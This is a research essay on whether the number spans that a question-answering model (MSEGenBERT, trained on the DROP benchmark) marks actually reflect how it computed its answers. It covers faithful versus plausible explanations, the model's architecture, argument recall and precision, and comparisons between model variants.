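# Do the evidence spans a model extracts show how it computed a numerical answer?

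## What are extracted evidence spans, and when do they explain an answer?

Some language models that answer questions about a text also mark spans, which are continuous stretches of the input such as a number or a phrase. A model may mark one part of the text and use another, so the marked spans are not always the reason for the answer, though readers tend to assume they are. Questions that require a calculation are a good place to look for this mismatch.

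In *What's in Your Head?*, Geva, Katz and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to mark the arguments, or operands, of a calculation, which are the numbers in the input that it uses. Their example is a question about how many people live in Cahul, Soroca and Orhei combined, based on Moldova's 2014 census. The passage gives 28,763 for Cahul, 22,196 for Soroca and 21,065 for Orhei, so the answer is 72,024. That total isn't in the passage, so a model cannot copy it and has to get it some other way, presumably by adding. The three arguments are in the passage, among a dozen other numbers (the year, urban and rural totals, two percentages, and the populations of larger places such as Chisinau and Ungheni).

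An extractive rationale is a set of input spans offered as the evidence for an answer. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) describes it as a subset of the input words and contrasts it with a free-text rationale, where the model writes an explanation in new sentences. For the census question, the obvious extractive rationale is the three populations.

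### The DROP benchmark

The census question comes from DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs), a benchmark, or fixed set of test questions with known answers. Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) designed it to require a model to find the right sentences and then add, count, sort or compare what it finds. They collected about 7,000 passages from Wikipedia, favouring history articles and summaries of American football games, which describe sequences of events and contain many numbers. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform then wrote at least twelve question-answer pairs for every batch of five passages. They could submit only questions that BiDAF, an older question-answering model running in the background, got wrong.

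This produced 96,567 questions: 77,409 for training, 9,536 for development and 9,622 for a hidden test. All questions about a passage are in the same split, so training on DROP does not expose a model to the test passages. An answer can be a span from the passage or the question, a date, or a number, and numbers make up 66.1% of the answers in the training set. When Dua and colleagues manually analyzed 350 questions, subtraction was the most common operation (28.8%), followed by counting (16.5%) and addition (11.7%). A question needed 2.18 separate spans on average, typically 26 words apart, and a fifth of the questions needed three or more. The census question therefore requires a reader to gather a relatively large amount of evidence, though its arithmetic is easy. Counting questions are more awkward because the passage may contain no numbers to add up. For example, the evidence for how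 many field goals a kicker made is a list of events.

Researchers usually report DROP scores as F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the reference answer. An answer that has part of a name right gets partial credit. But if the number in the answer differs from the number in the reference, F1 is 0 regardless of the other words. An answer of 72,025 to the census question therefore scores 0, just as an answer of 5 would.

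In 2019, the best existing system that Dua and colleagues tried scored 32.7, and their own new model scored 47.0. The researchers themselves scored 96.4 on 560 of the test questions. The model that Geva and colleagues examined two years later scored about 70 on the development questions. Current models score much higher. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists F1 scores of 88.2, 88.6 and 88.7 for three DeepSeek base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants and were given one worked example in the prompt.

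Even those figures probably understate what models can do, because DROP has many bad questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 250 questions and checked by hand every one on which at least one leading model disagreed with the reference answer. They removed 41 as ambiguous or badly posed and found the reference answer wrong for 6 more. On the remaining 209, OpenAI's o1 model at its high reasoning setting made no errors and DeepSeek-R1 made six. Across all the models they tested, 77% of the apparent errors on the original questions came from faults in the benchmark. Both o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are now old models. DROP is still used mostly as a routine check and as a source of questions for other work. For instance, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses a filtered set of 4,732 of its sorting, counting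 and time questions for training. A model that scores 70 is small for its period, and it may not handle numbers the same way as a system that rarely gets these questions wrong.

### Plausible spans and faithful spans

Suppose a model answers 72,024 and marks the three populations. Those spans can convince a reader without showing how the model got its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. For spans, plausibility means marking what a person would have marked, and faithfulness means marking what the model used.

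Plausibility and faithfulness can each occur without the other. A model might mark 28,763, 22,196 and 21,065 but get its total from somewhere else. The same question and answer may have been in its training data, or it may have produced a number of about the right size that happened to be correct. The marks would then be plausible but unfaithful, and a reader couldn't tell from the page.

Now suppose the model marks Ungheni's 32,828 and the figures for Cahul and Soroca, and answers 83,787. Anyone who checks will see that it picked the wrong towns. But 83,787 is exactly the sum of the three marked numbers, and if the model did add them, its spans are faithful but implausible. This is the more useful of the two outputs for someone trying to repair the model, because it shows where the model went wrong.

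People who build systems with plausible but unfaithful explanations mostly do so by accident, because it is easy to do. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, which produces a justification after the model has decided. Training rewards the generator for sounding like a person, but nothing makes its text reflect how the model decided. They consider this dangerous when people act on the explanation, as when a judge reads why a model expects a defendant to reoffend and believes that the text reports the model's reasoning. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), defines plausibility more precisely as how convincing an explanation is, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful.

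They argue that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgements of quality nor answers that humans have supplied. People cannot see what the model did, so they can only report what they would have expected it to do. The usual recall and precision scores compare a model's spans with the arguments that crowdworkers marked, so by this standard they measure plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating an explanation's usefulness as proof that it shows what the model used. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model used. Similarly, evidence spans that look right mainly when a numerical answer is right could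 help users decide when to rely on the model, without showing whether it had calculated with them.

They argue that an explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong about some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which kind of input, rather than give up on finding faithful explanations. Six years later, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts their definition. It adds that, since nobody can directly observe how a model decides, every test of faithfulness is indirect and rests on its own assumptions, and different tests can give different results.

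### Why numerical questions suit the problem, and where they fall short

Two careful readers judging whether a film review is favourable might reasonably mark different words as evidence. The census question leaves much less room for disagreement, because the correct calculation needs three particular numbers and no others, and a person can list them before looking at any model. A model that reliably answers such questions correctly on passages it has not seen before must be getting information from those numbers somehow, so the list is some evidence of what a successful model used, as well as what people expect. This softens the strict rule above a little. However, the list does not show whether the spans the model marked came from the same process as its answer, and it does not help explain wrong answers, where the model may have used anything.

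Numbers also allow an unusually exact test of cause. A common check on an explanation is to erase the words it picks out and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this check assumes each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which many people doubt. In a sum, each number does contribute independently to the correct answer. Adding 1,000 to Cahul's population should raise the total to 73,024, and changing Ungheni's should leave the total the same. A researcher can therefore predict how much the answer should change, as well as whether it should change at all. An intervention of this kind (a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal values) can count against a model that merely reacts to any disturbance. Other operations are less suited to this test. For example, adding 1,000 people to Cahul does not change which of the three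 towns is largest.

Extracted spans can identify the numbers in a calculation without showing which operation the model used. Suppose a model marks the populations of Cahul and Soroca, which total 50,959 and differ by 6,567. A question about the total and a question about the difference have the same arguments, so they would get the same extractive rationale. In the census question, the word "combined" signals addition, but a list of arguments omits that word, and marking it would not prove that the model had added anything.

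Wiegreffe and colleagues make this point more generally about questions that require reasoning. Selected input words necessarily fall short as an explanation because at least one step of the reasoning is not in the input. They also examined sufficiency, the requirement that a rationale be enough to reach the answer without the rest of the input. On one set of commonsense questions, a model given only the answer choices and a human-written rationale chose correctly 68.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for a model that also received the question. Even these rationales, which were whole sentences, depended on the question, and three population figures on their own depend on it far more.

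Nor does a correct answer settle which calculation produced it. Dua and colleagues ran into this when they trained semantic parsers, programs that translate a question into a formal expression which a computer then evaluates. The training data held the final answers and no expressions, so they searched for any expression that came out at the right value. In a sample of 60 questions, they found only 8 for which the search had turned up an expression that also matched what the question meant. The rest reached the right value by an irrelevant route. This should be a bigger worry when the answer is 3 than when it is 72,024, since few wrong calculations land on a five-digit number by luck, but many DROP answers are small. (How much of the operation one can recover from the inputs and the answer together is a question of its own.)

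### Encoder, decoder, attention and head

A basic description of a language model's parts shows how it could mark one set of numbers and calculate with another. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the single digits of a number. The encoder, the part of the model that processes the input, then turns each token into a vector, a list of numerical values that represents the token in its context. The vector for the first digit of 28,763 can therefore also carry the information that the digit is part of Cahul's population figure.

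The decoder produces the answer one token at a time (7, then 2, then 0 and so on). At every step it draws on the encoder's vectors through a mechanism called attention, which gives each position in the input a weight and blends the contents of all the positions in proportion to those weights. Because the weights and the contents are separate, a researcher can keep the weights fixed and swap the contents of two positions, so that the decoder applies the weight for one digit's position to a different digit. Jacovi and Goldberg cite several studies that cast doubt on attention weights as faithful explanations, which is one reason to change something and watch the output rather than assume the model used the most heavily weighted numbers. Most current large language models use a single decoder both to process the input and to generate the output, but they also rely on attention.

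A head is a small output network on top of a shared language model, trained for one kind of output. (An "attention head" is something else, a unit inside the attention mechanism.) Geva and colleagues' model has an extraction head, which marks spans of the input, and a generation head, the decoder, which writes numbers. The generation head supplies the answer to the census question. The extraction head can also process that question, but the system would normally discard the spans it marks.

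The generation head does not take the marked spans as input, so it would write the same number if the extraction head marked Chisinau instead. We may still learn something about the number from the spans, because both heads work from the same encoder vectors. If the encoder has made the populations of Cahul, Soroca and Orhei stand out, both heads could use that.

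## How does a model both extract spans and generate a number?

The model in the 2021 experiment is a modified version of GenBERT, which Geva, Gupta and Berant described in *Injecting Numerical Reasoning Skills into Language Models* (2020). GenBERT builds on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is only an encoder, so GenBERT adds a decoder to write the answers. The decoder uses the same weights (the values a model learns in training) as the encoder, so it starts with what BERT had already learned about language. A small extra layer after each lets the encoder and decoder produce different vectors.

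Most DROP models of the time picked out numbers and left the arithmetic to a calculator, which restricted them to the few operations their designers had built in. Geva, Gupta and Berant also objected that a calculator that runs only at the very end can't help when the model needs a sum to find the answer. It can answer how many yards a player threw in total, but not who threw 45 yards in total, because the model needs the players' totals before it can choose a name. GenBERT therefore does its arithmetic inside the network, which makes it more flexible but leaves no list of chosen numbers for a researcher to look up.

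### Three ways to answer

GenBERT has one head for spans in the passage and one for spans in the question, with the decoder as its generation head. A small classifier reads the encoder's output and gives each head a probability. To get the probability of an answer, one adds up the contributions of the heads, written h:

P(answer | input) = Σₕ P(h | input) × P(answer | input, h)

The input is the question and the passage. One DROP passage describes two art galleries, Hughes/Donahue, founded in 2007, and Art Euphoric, founded in 2008, and a question asks which came later. All three heads can produce the right answer, because the name Art Euphoric appears in both the passage and the question, and the decoder can also generate it. Suppose the classifier assigns 0.6 to the passage head, 0.3 to the question head and 0.1 to the decoder, and these heads assign the right answer probabilities of 0.8,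 0.7 and 0.2, respectively. Multiplying each head's probability by its classifier weight and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.21 + 0.02, or 0.71. Training increases this total without specifying which head should produce the answer.

### Writing a number one digit at a time

BERT normally splits a rare word or number into pieces that are common in its training text. It might split 28763 into 287 and 63, and split a similar number at a different point. GenBERT instead splits every number into single digits. This choice is based on *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (2019), which reports that models that read characters capture a number's size better than models that read word pieces, such as BERT. With BERT's usual splitting, GenBERT failed to learn the arithmetic exercises it was trained on.

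The decoder writes digits from left to right, and the probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of its digits, each given the digits already written. This order makes addition harder because carries come from the right. In the census question, the ten-thousands digits of the three populations add up to 6 and the thousands digits to 11, so the first digit of the total is 7. The second digit is 1 or 2, depending on whether the hundreds column produces a carry. The hundreds digits add up to only 8, but the tens digits add up to 21, which brings the hundreds to 10 and produces the carry. A model that used only the thousands and hundreds columns to choose the second digit could not determine whether the total was 71,024 or 72,024.

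Some newer models seem to look only one column ahead. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two fairly small open models that write numbers one digit at a time, on sums of two three-digit numbers. Looking one column ahead is enough to get the first digit right unless the middle digits add up to 9. They calculated that a model that did this and otherwise guessed would get 97.4% of first digits right. Gemma got 97.1% without a worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral got 94.6% and 97.5%. Both did badly on a separate set of sums whose middle digits added up to 9. The models were given the numbers to add, so a wrong total does not show that a model used the wrong numbers. GenBERT was not part of this test, but it also dropped digits. It answered one DROP question with 110,100 instead of 1,130,100.

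Current models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use single digits, while newer Llama models and the latest open GPT models have a token for every number of up to three digits. The choice affects how much a model must compute at once. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small models on three-digit addition and varied how they split the input and, separately, the output. The models learned quickly and reliably when they wrote single digits, units first, even if they read each number as one token. They learned less reliably when they had to write the whole result as one token, however they read the input.

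The researchers then had the digit-writing models write in the normal order, hundreds first. Before writing anything, these models now held some information about the second digit in their internal values. A simple classifier could identify that digit 29% of the time (up from 11%) in models that read single digits, and 69% of the time (up from 12%) in models that read whole numbers. So the models worked ahead to some extent when the first digit required it.

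Even models that read a three-digit number as one token appear to add each digit position separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in Llama 3 and OLMo 2. They gave a model 347 + 231 and replaced the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512. If the group handles only units, the answer should change from 578 to 573. On sums without carries, such replacements in Llama 3 8B produced exactly the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds.

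### Learning arithmetic from made-up examples

Trained on DROP alone, GenBERT had an F1 of 49.3, roughly 20 points below earlier models. Geva, Gupta and Berant concluded that a model could not easily learn arithmetic from DROP alone, so they wrote programs to generate more training examples. One set of a million examples included bare expressions, such as −1088.5 + 1337 + 90.6 with the answer 339.1, as well as problems about the largest of several numbers, the time between two dates and the percentage remaining. Because these inputs are so short, GenBERT might have learned to calculate only at the start of a text. To prevent this, the researchers shifted the tokens' position labels by a random amount.

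Another 2.5 million examples were word problems about history or American football. A program generated them by filling in 12 sentence patterns from a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words, keeping track of who owned what. In one problem, a king has 801 soldiers and 109 citizens, and a commander receives 609 soldiers from the king. The question is how many more soldiers than citizens the king has. He has 192 soldiers left, so the answer is 83. One question pattern is how many of something there were in several places "combined", which is almost exactly the form of the census question.

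During this training, GenBERT also continued BERT's original task of filling in hidden words. When the researchers left that task out of the training on expressions, GenBERT scored about three points lower than BERT on SQuAD, a benchmark of ordinary reading questions.

GenBERT learned the exercises well, with more than 96% of its answers correct on both kinds. The researchers then trained it on DROP, with these F1 scores on the development questions:

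| Practice before DROP | All questions | Number answers | Single-span answers | Multi-span answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 42.3 | 67.3 | 21.1 |
| Expressions | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 24.2 |
| Word problems | 67.8 | 69.2 | 72.6 | 22.0 |
| Both | 72.3 | 75.2 | 74.5 | 24.2 |

Most of the improvement was on questions with numerical answers. The census question is still fairly hard for GenBERT. The integers in the practice material ran from 0 to 20,000, and all three populations are larger, although DROP's own training questions include numbers above 20,000. On a separate collection of word problems, GenBERT failed completely when a calculation had more than three terms, and the census sum has three.

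GenBERT learned from questions paired with their answers in both the practice material and DROP. Neither dataset had labels marking which numbers an answer came from.

### A head that can mark several spans

GenBERT's span heads return one span each, which explains the low scores in the last column of the table. Such a head could mark Cahul's population or Soroca's, but not both. For the 2021 experiment, Geva and colleagues therefore used a different extraction head, taken from *A Simple and Effective Model for Answering Multi-span Questions* (Segal, Efrat and colleagues, 2019). They called the new model MSEGenBERT, where MSE stands for multi-span extraction.

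The new head gives every token one of three labels: B for the beginning of a span, I for the inside of a span and O for outside. If each digit is its own token, a marked 28763 gets the labels B I I I I, and the words around it get O. A standard search finds the most probable sequence of labels in which no I comes straight after an O. Each B starts a new span, so the head can mark any number of spans, including none.

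DROP gives the text of an answer but not its position, so the correct position is ambiguous when the text occurs more than once. Segal and colleagues illustrate this with the input X Y Z Y Z and an answer consisting of X and Z. Three labellings are correct, BOBOO, BOOOB and BOBOB, because the head may mark either Z or both. They trained the head to raise the combined probability of all the correct labellings. If a passage uses the same figure for two different things, this training does not favour the occurrence that supports the answer.

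In MSEGenBERT, the extraction head is a single linear layer, so a token's score for each label is a weighted sum of the values in its vector. The head can do little by itself, so the spans it marks depend heavily on what the encoder has put into the vectors.

Geva and colleagues started from the version of GenBERT already trained on both expressions and word problems, and trained the new model on DROP. The extraction head learned only from questions whose answers are spans of the input. Some of those answers are numbers, such as the length of the longest field goal, so the head was trained to mark numbers that answer a question, but never numbers from which an answer must be calculated. It also had little training in marking several spans at once, since fewer than 5% of DROP examples have answers with more than one span.

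### Target and non-target heads

The target head for a question is the output head that supplies the model's answer, and any other output head is a non-target head for that question. The extraction head is the target head for "Which gallery opened later?" but the non-target head for "How many years apart did the galleries open?", where the generation head supplies the answer.

Geva and colleagues print the census question and its annotated arguments but not the model's output, so this is how a successful run would go. The input begins with a special token that represents the whole input. The classifier uses the encoder's vector for that token to choose the generation head. The decoder then generates 7, 2, 0, 2, 4 and a stop marker.

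The researchers also ran the extraction head on the same vectors and kept its labels, which a system in ordinary use would discard. The head might mark the populations of Cahul, Soroca and Orhei, or only one of them, or Chisinau's. (How often it marks the right numbers is a matter for the comparison with the crowdworkers' annotations.)

Training doesn't directly teach the extraction head what to do here, as the formula for the answer's probability shows. Since 72,024 is not in the input, the extraction head gives it a probability of 0, leaving only the generation head's term. If the classifier gives the generation head 0.95 and the decoder gives the right number 0.6, the total is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Changing the extraction head's own weights cannot raise that total, so training on a question of this kind doesn't change them. It does change the encoder, and therefore the vectors that the extraction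 head takes as input.

### Why the discarded output might mean something

The non-target output could be arbitrary. Geva and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the encoder identifies the type of question and produces unrelated vectors for each type. On a number question, the extraction head would then receive vectors quite unlike those it trained on. The encoder's output must differ somewhat between number and span questions, because otherwise the classifier could not choose a head.

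At the other extreme, the encoder builds similar vectors for both kinds of question, and the extraction head's labels give some evidence of what information is available to the decoder. This seems likely for DROP, because both kinds of question are about the same passages (with about 14 questions per passage in Dua and colleagues' training set) and require much of the same work. For example, a model has to find the field goals in a passage whether the question is who kicked the longest one or how much longer it was than the shortest.

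Work on other language tasks also suggests that a shared encoder reuses its parts. *The Stem Cell Hypothesis* (2021) reports that a model trained on several tasks relied on nearly the same attention heads as models trained on a single task. The paper's hypothesis is that very different tasks compete for these heads and get worse results when trained together. If so, tasks can share heads even when sharing worsens their results, and sharing does not guarantee that one task's output will make sense when the model is given another task's input.

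The extraction head could also mark the right numbers because it learned to answer simpler questions. The census question resembles three questions about how many people live in Cahul, in Soroca and in Orhei. The extraction head was trained on questions like these, whose answers are spans. It could mark the three populations because each looks like the answer to part of the census question, even if the decoder got its total in some other way. To check this, one could train the same kind of extraction head on span questions alone, without a generation head. If that head marks the three populations just as often, learning to calculate contributed little to the original head's choice of spans.

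## How closely do the extracted spans match the numbers the answer needs?

DROP gives answers but doesn't list the numbers used to compute them. To score the spans that a system would normally discard, Geva and colleagues took 400 development questions whose answers are numbers that don't appear in the input, and asked crowdworkers to mark the arguments in the passage. The workers marked 1.95 arguments per question on average, fewer than the three in the census question.

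Some calculations also need a number that isn't in the text. One of GenBERT's practice exercises gives sunbirds as 33.2% of a total and asks what percentage is not sunbirds. The answer is 66.8, but the only argument in the text is 33.2, because the 100 comes from knowing what a percentage is. Geva, Gupta and Berant based the operations in their exercises on DROP, so some of the 400 questions probably have a single argument for the same reason. A head that marks only one span can still get a perfect score on those questions.

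### Argument recall and argument precision

Call the set of annotated arguments for a question G and the set of extracted spans P. Then |G| and |P| are the sizes of the two sets, and |P ∩ G| is how many items they have in common. The two scores are:

argument recall = |P ∩ G| / |G|

argument precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|

Recall is the share of the needed numbers that the head found, and precision is the share of its spans that were needed. Geva and colleagues calculated both for each question and averaged them across questions. They also counted the questions with perfect recall.

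They print three examples of annotated and extracted numbers, which show how the scores work:

| Annotated arguments | Extracted spans | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26, 48 | 26, 48 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 31.7, 20.1 | 31.7 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 1923, 1922 | 1923, 1937, 1922 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |

Over these three questions, average recall is 0.83, average precision is 0.89, and two of the three have perfect recall. The question about 1923 and 1922 is one of those two, even though the head also marked 1937. Perfect recall doesn't mean that the marked numbers are the same as the numbers the answer needs, and a head could get it on every question by marking every number in the passage. The census passage contains 15 numbers, so marking all of them would give a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 3/15, or 0.20.

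When a span or an argument contains both a number and text, only the numeric part counts. One DROP passage mentions the "15-year-long Great Turkish War", which began in 1683, and a question asks when the war ended. If the worker marks "15-year-long" and the head marks "15", the two match.

This avoids a problem that affects most work on extracted evidence. For *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026), annotators highlighted the passages of research papers that answer a query. The paper describes a case in which an annotator marks two stretches of 45 characters with a gap of 10 between them, and a model marks all 100 characters. The model's precision and recall are both 0 if spans must match exactly, but 0.9 and 1.0 if the comparison is between the words covered. Checking whether the head marked a particular number, such as 28,763, leaves less room for this kind of disagreement.

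Comparing the numbers still takes some judgement. A DROP passage about a military expedition begins "Twenty-five of his 150 men were sick", and Geva and colleagues do not say how they compared numbers written as words. *FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers about company finances, applies the same two formulas to the numbers in a model's written answer. It accepts a number within 1% of the reference and treats 3 million and 3,000,000 as equal. An extraction head needs these allowances less because it copies from the passage.

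### The match on DROP

One possible check, mentioned at the end of the previous section, is to train the extraction head on span questions alone and see whether it still marks the right numbers. Geva and colleagues trained such a model, called MSEBERT. They also trained three variants of MSEGenBERT in which the extraction head and the decoder have less in common. Two have extraction heads with two and four layers instead of one, and the third has a decoder with its own weights.

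| Model | Recall | Precision | Perfect recall | Spans per question | F1, all of DROP | F1, span questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSEGenBERT | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.1 | 70.4 | 63.0 |
| MSEBERT (span questions only) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 35.6 | 64.3 |
| Two-layer extraction head | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 1.2 | 70.4 | 64.1 |
| Four-layer extraction head | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 70.6 | 63.7 |
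| Decoder with its own weights | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 1.2 | 71.0 | 64.8 |

The first four columns come from the 400 annotated questions and the F1 scores from the development set.

MSEGenBERT's extraction head found more than half of the arguments, although it wasn't trained to find them. The span-only head found a fifth. The span-only head was just as good at the questions it had trained on (64.3 against 63.0), so its poor match doesn't mean it was a worse extractor in general. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the gap either. Another sample of 400 could easily move the 0.41 for perfect recall by five points in either direction, but the gap is 31 points. However, each model has only one score, so it's unclear how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

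For anyone who wants to read the spans as an explanation, these numbers are less encouraging. On 59% of the questions, MSEGenBERT's head missed at least one argument, and about four in ten of its spans were not arguments. If it marks two numbers for a question, a reader can't assume that both belong to the calculation or that there isn't a third. (The head did find more of the arguments on questions that the model answered well, which the next section takes up.)

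Geva and colleagues also compared how many spans the head and the workers marked. The averages were close, at 2.12 for the head and 1.95 for the workers, and when the counts differed, the head most often marked one span too many. The ratio of the head's count to the workers' count, calculated for each question, averaged 1.2, which they take as a sign of good agreement on individual questions. I don't think an average can show this, because a question with far too many spans can cancel out one with too few, as when ratios of 0.4 and 2.0 average 1.2.

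Finding every relevant number is still hard for some current models, even when they are told to. In *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models groups of three excerpts from annual reports in English, French and Greek. In one task, the models had to name the accounting concept, such as revenue, that a set of marked numbers shared. In another, they had to select every number that expressed a given concept, about 8 out of 41.

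Eight of the models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, named the right concept 97.3% to 99.4% of the time, but they missed at least one of the numbers in 26.6% to 41.9% of the groups where they got the concept right. Qwen3.8-27B had the worst figure, but it failed to give a valid answer on about a third of the selection tasks, so part of its score reflects unfinished answers. Misses were more common in groups with more numbers to find. Gemini's rate was 27.7% with three to six targets and 46.3% with seven or more.

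The models tested are mostly smaller and cheaper, and the researchers turned off reasoning for the four they accessed through a company's interface. The task involves no calculation, so it can't show which numbers a model uses to compute an answer. The results do suggest that a missing span is weak evidence that a model didn't use a number, since a model can recognize what a number means and still leave it out of a list.

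Qian and colleagues also report that the best model selected exactly the right set, with nothing missing or extra, in 71.8% of groups. Geva and colleagues don't report this rate for DROP, but it can't be higher than the 41% with perfect recall, and questions like the one about 1923 and 1922 would lower it.

### Is the span-only model a fair comparison?

MSEBERT marks one span per question, and one span normally covers one number, so it had little chance of perfect recall on a question with two arguments. Some of MSEGenBERT's advantage in recall must come from marking twice as many spans.

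Even with this limit, a head that marked one correct number for every question would have a precision of 1.0 and a recall of at least 0.51. Its recall on a question with k arguments would be 1/k, and the average of 1/k is never less than 1 divided by the average of k, which is 1.95 here. MSEBERT had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.20, so its main problem was that the one number it marked was usually wrong.

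The three variants marked 1.2 spans per question, with recall of 0.47 or 0.48 and precision of about 0.7. They closed 27 or 28 points of the 36-point recall gap between MSEBERT and MSEGenBERT while marking only slightly more spans than MSEBERT.

A more serious difficulty is that MSEBERT differs from the other models in several ways at once. It has no generation head, and it never trained on questions that need a calculation, which make up a large part of DROP. Dua and colleagues had to leave out 45% of the training questions when they trained models that could only return a span of the passage. Their span-only BERT model gave exactly the right answer to 64.6% of the development questions with single-span answers and 14.5% of those with number answers.

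MSEBERT may also have missed the practice stage. Every version of MSEGenBERT started from GenBERT after that stage, but Geva and colleagues don't make clear whether MSEBERT did too. If it didn't, the comparison includes the effect of millions of extra arithmetic examples. According to *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* (2021), GenBERT's practice word problems have the same main subjects and operations as DROP, similar vocabulary and numbers of similar size.

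So the higher recall could come from learning to calculate while learning to extract, or from having seen this kind of question before. If it comes from familiarity, the spans may not show how the model computed its answer, because an encoder that has seen "how many more" questions might make the relevant numbers stand out even if the decoder doesn't use them.

The training on DROP partly answers this worry. On number questions, the encoder could learn only through the classifier's choice of head and the digits the decoder had to write. The classifier only has to identify the type of question, which doesn't require finding Cahul's population. So if the encoder learned to pick out particular numbers at this stage, it probably did so through training the decoder to write the right answer. The worry is harder to dismiss for the practice stage, which also included filling in hidden words. That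 could make a model familiar with such passages without any arithmetic.

Two more models would help to separate the explanations. One would start from the practised GenBERT and train only on span questions. The other would train on all of DROP's questions but, for each number question, would predict only the type of answer and not calculate the answer itself. If either model marked the arguments about as well as MSEGenBERT, the match would not be a result of learning to answer DROP's number questions.

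Geva and colleagues also tested the models on MAWPS, a collection of short arithmetic word problems that the models had not been trained on. The jointly trained head again tended to mark several spans, unlike the head trained without a decoder. But nobody annotated the arguments in these problems, so the result only shows how many spans each head marked. *Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Module Networks for Numerical Reasoning* points out that GenBERT's practice problems have the same structure as several of the standard word-problem collections, so the MAWPS problems were not entirely new to the model.

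### Does sharing weights explain the match?

Geva and colleagues call one head's effect on another "steering" and suggest that it occurs when the heads share most of their parameters. MSEGenBERT's decoder uses the encoder's weights, and the model's extraction head is small, so training the decoder to write numbers changes nearly everything the extraction head depends on. A deeper extraction head can do more of its own processing, and a decoder with separate weights can learn arithmetic without changing the encoder as directly.

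The variants fit this explanation in one respect. Their heads went back to marking 1.2 spans per question, close to what they were trained to do. Segal and colleagues note that in DROP, questions with a single-span answer outnumber those with several spans by about seven to one. Perfect recall fell from 0.41 to around 0.25, while the models' F1 on DROP stayed the same or rose slightly.

But precision rose from 0.60 to about 0.70, so it isn't obvious that the variants were worse at finding arguments. The harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is a common way to combine the two scores. Computed from the averages in the table, it is 0.58 for MSEGenBERT and 0.57 or 0.58 for the variants, compared with 0.25 for MSEBERT. Reducing the sharing raised precision and lowered recall, but by this measure it barely changed the head's overall performance.

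Changing only the prompt can shift a model's balance between precision and recall. Recski and colleagues gave the language model Mistral Small two prompts for the same extraction task. With the prompt that encouraged it to select more, recall rose from 56% to 73% and precision fell from 40% to 34%. The harmonic mean of the two hardly changed (46.9% and 46.6%).

Readers who want to redo the calculation need all the arguments, which MSEGenBERT supplies more often. The variants are better for judging whether a marked number matters.

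In all the variants, both heads still take the same encoder's vectors as input, and the decoder's errors still change that encoder during training. The results suggest that a shared encoder is enough for most of the match, and that tying the decoder's weights to it mainly affects how many spans the head marks. They can't show what would happen with no sharing at all.

### Supporting facts and summaries

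Geva and colleagues looked for the same effect in two other models that don't calculate. Both use HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from more than one paragraph. Its annotators marked the sentences that provide evidence for each answer, called supporting facts.

One model has a head that extracts a span and a classifier that can answer "yes" or "no". Researchers trained the extraction head only on questions whose answer is a span, then examined what it marked on yes/no questions. One question was whether the bands Goo Goo Dolls and Echosmith formed in the same city. The head's five most probable spans included a sentence about Goo Goo Dolls forming in Buffalo, New York, and one about Echosmith forming in Chino, California. A person would cite these two facts to support the correct answer, "no".

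The score here, Recall@5, is the share of supporting facts that the five most probable spans cover. A span covers a fact if it lies inside that sentence and is more than a single common word such as "the". The jointly trained head covered every supporting fact on 60.5% of the yes/no questions, compared with 53.9% for a head trained without the classifier. With a deeper head, the figure was 56.8%. (The paper describes the gain from joint training as 10.9%, but the difference is 6.6 percentage points.)

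This gain is much smaller than the one on DROP, and the comparison is fairer. Yes/no questions are a small part of HotpotQA, so the span-only model missed little of the training data. The researchers also took five spans from each model, so neither could score higher by marking more. Most of the match was already there without joint training. It would be useful to score the DROP models the same way, using the two numbers that each head ranks as most likely to begin a span. If MSEBERT's second choice is often correct, the gap on DROP would shrink.

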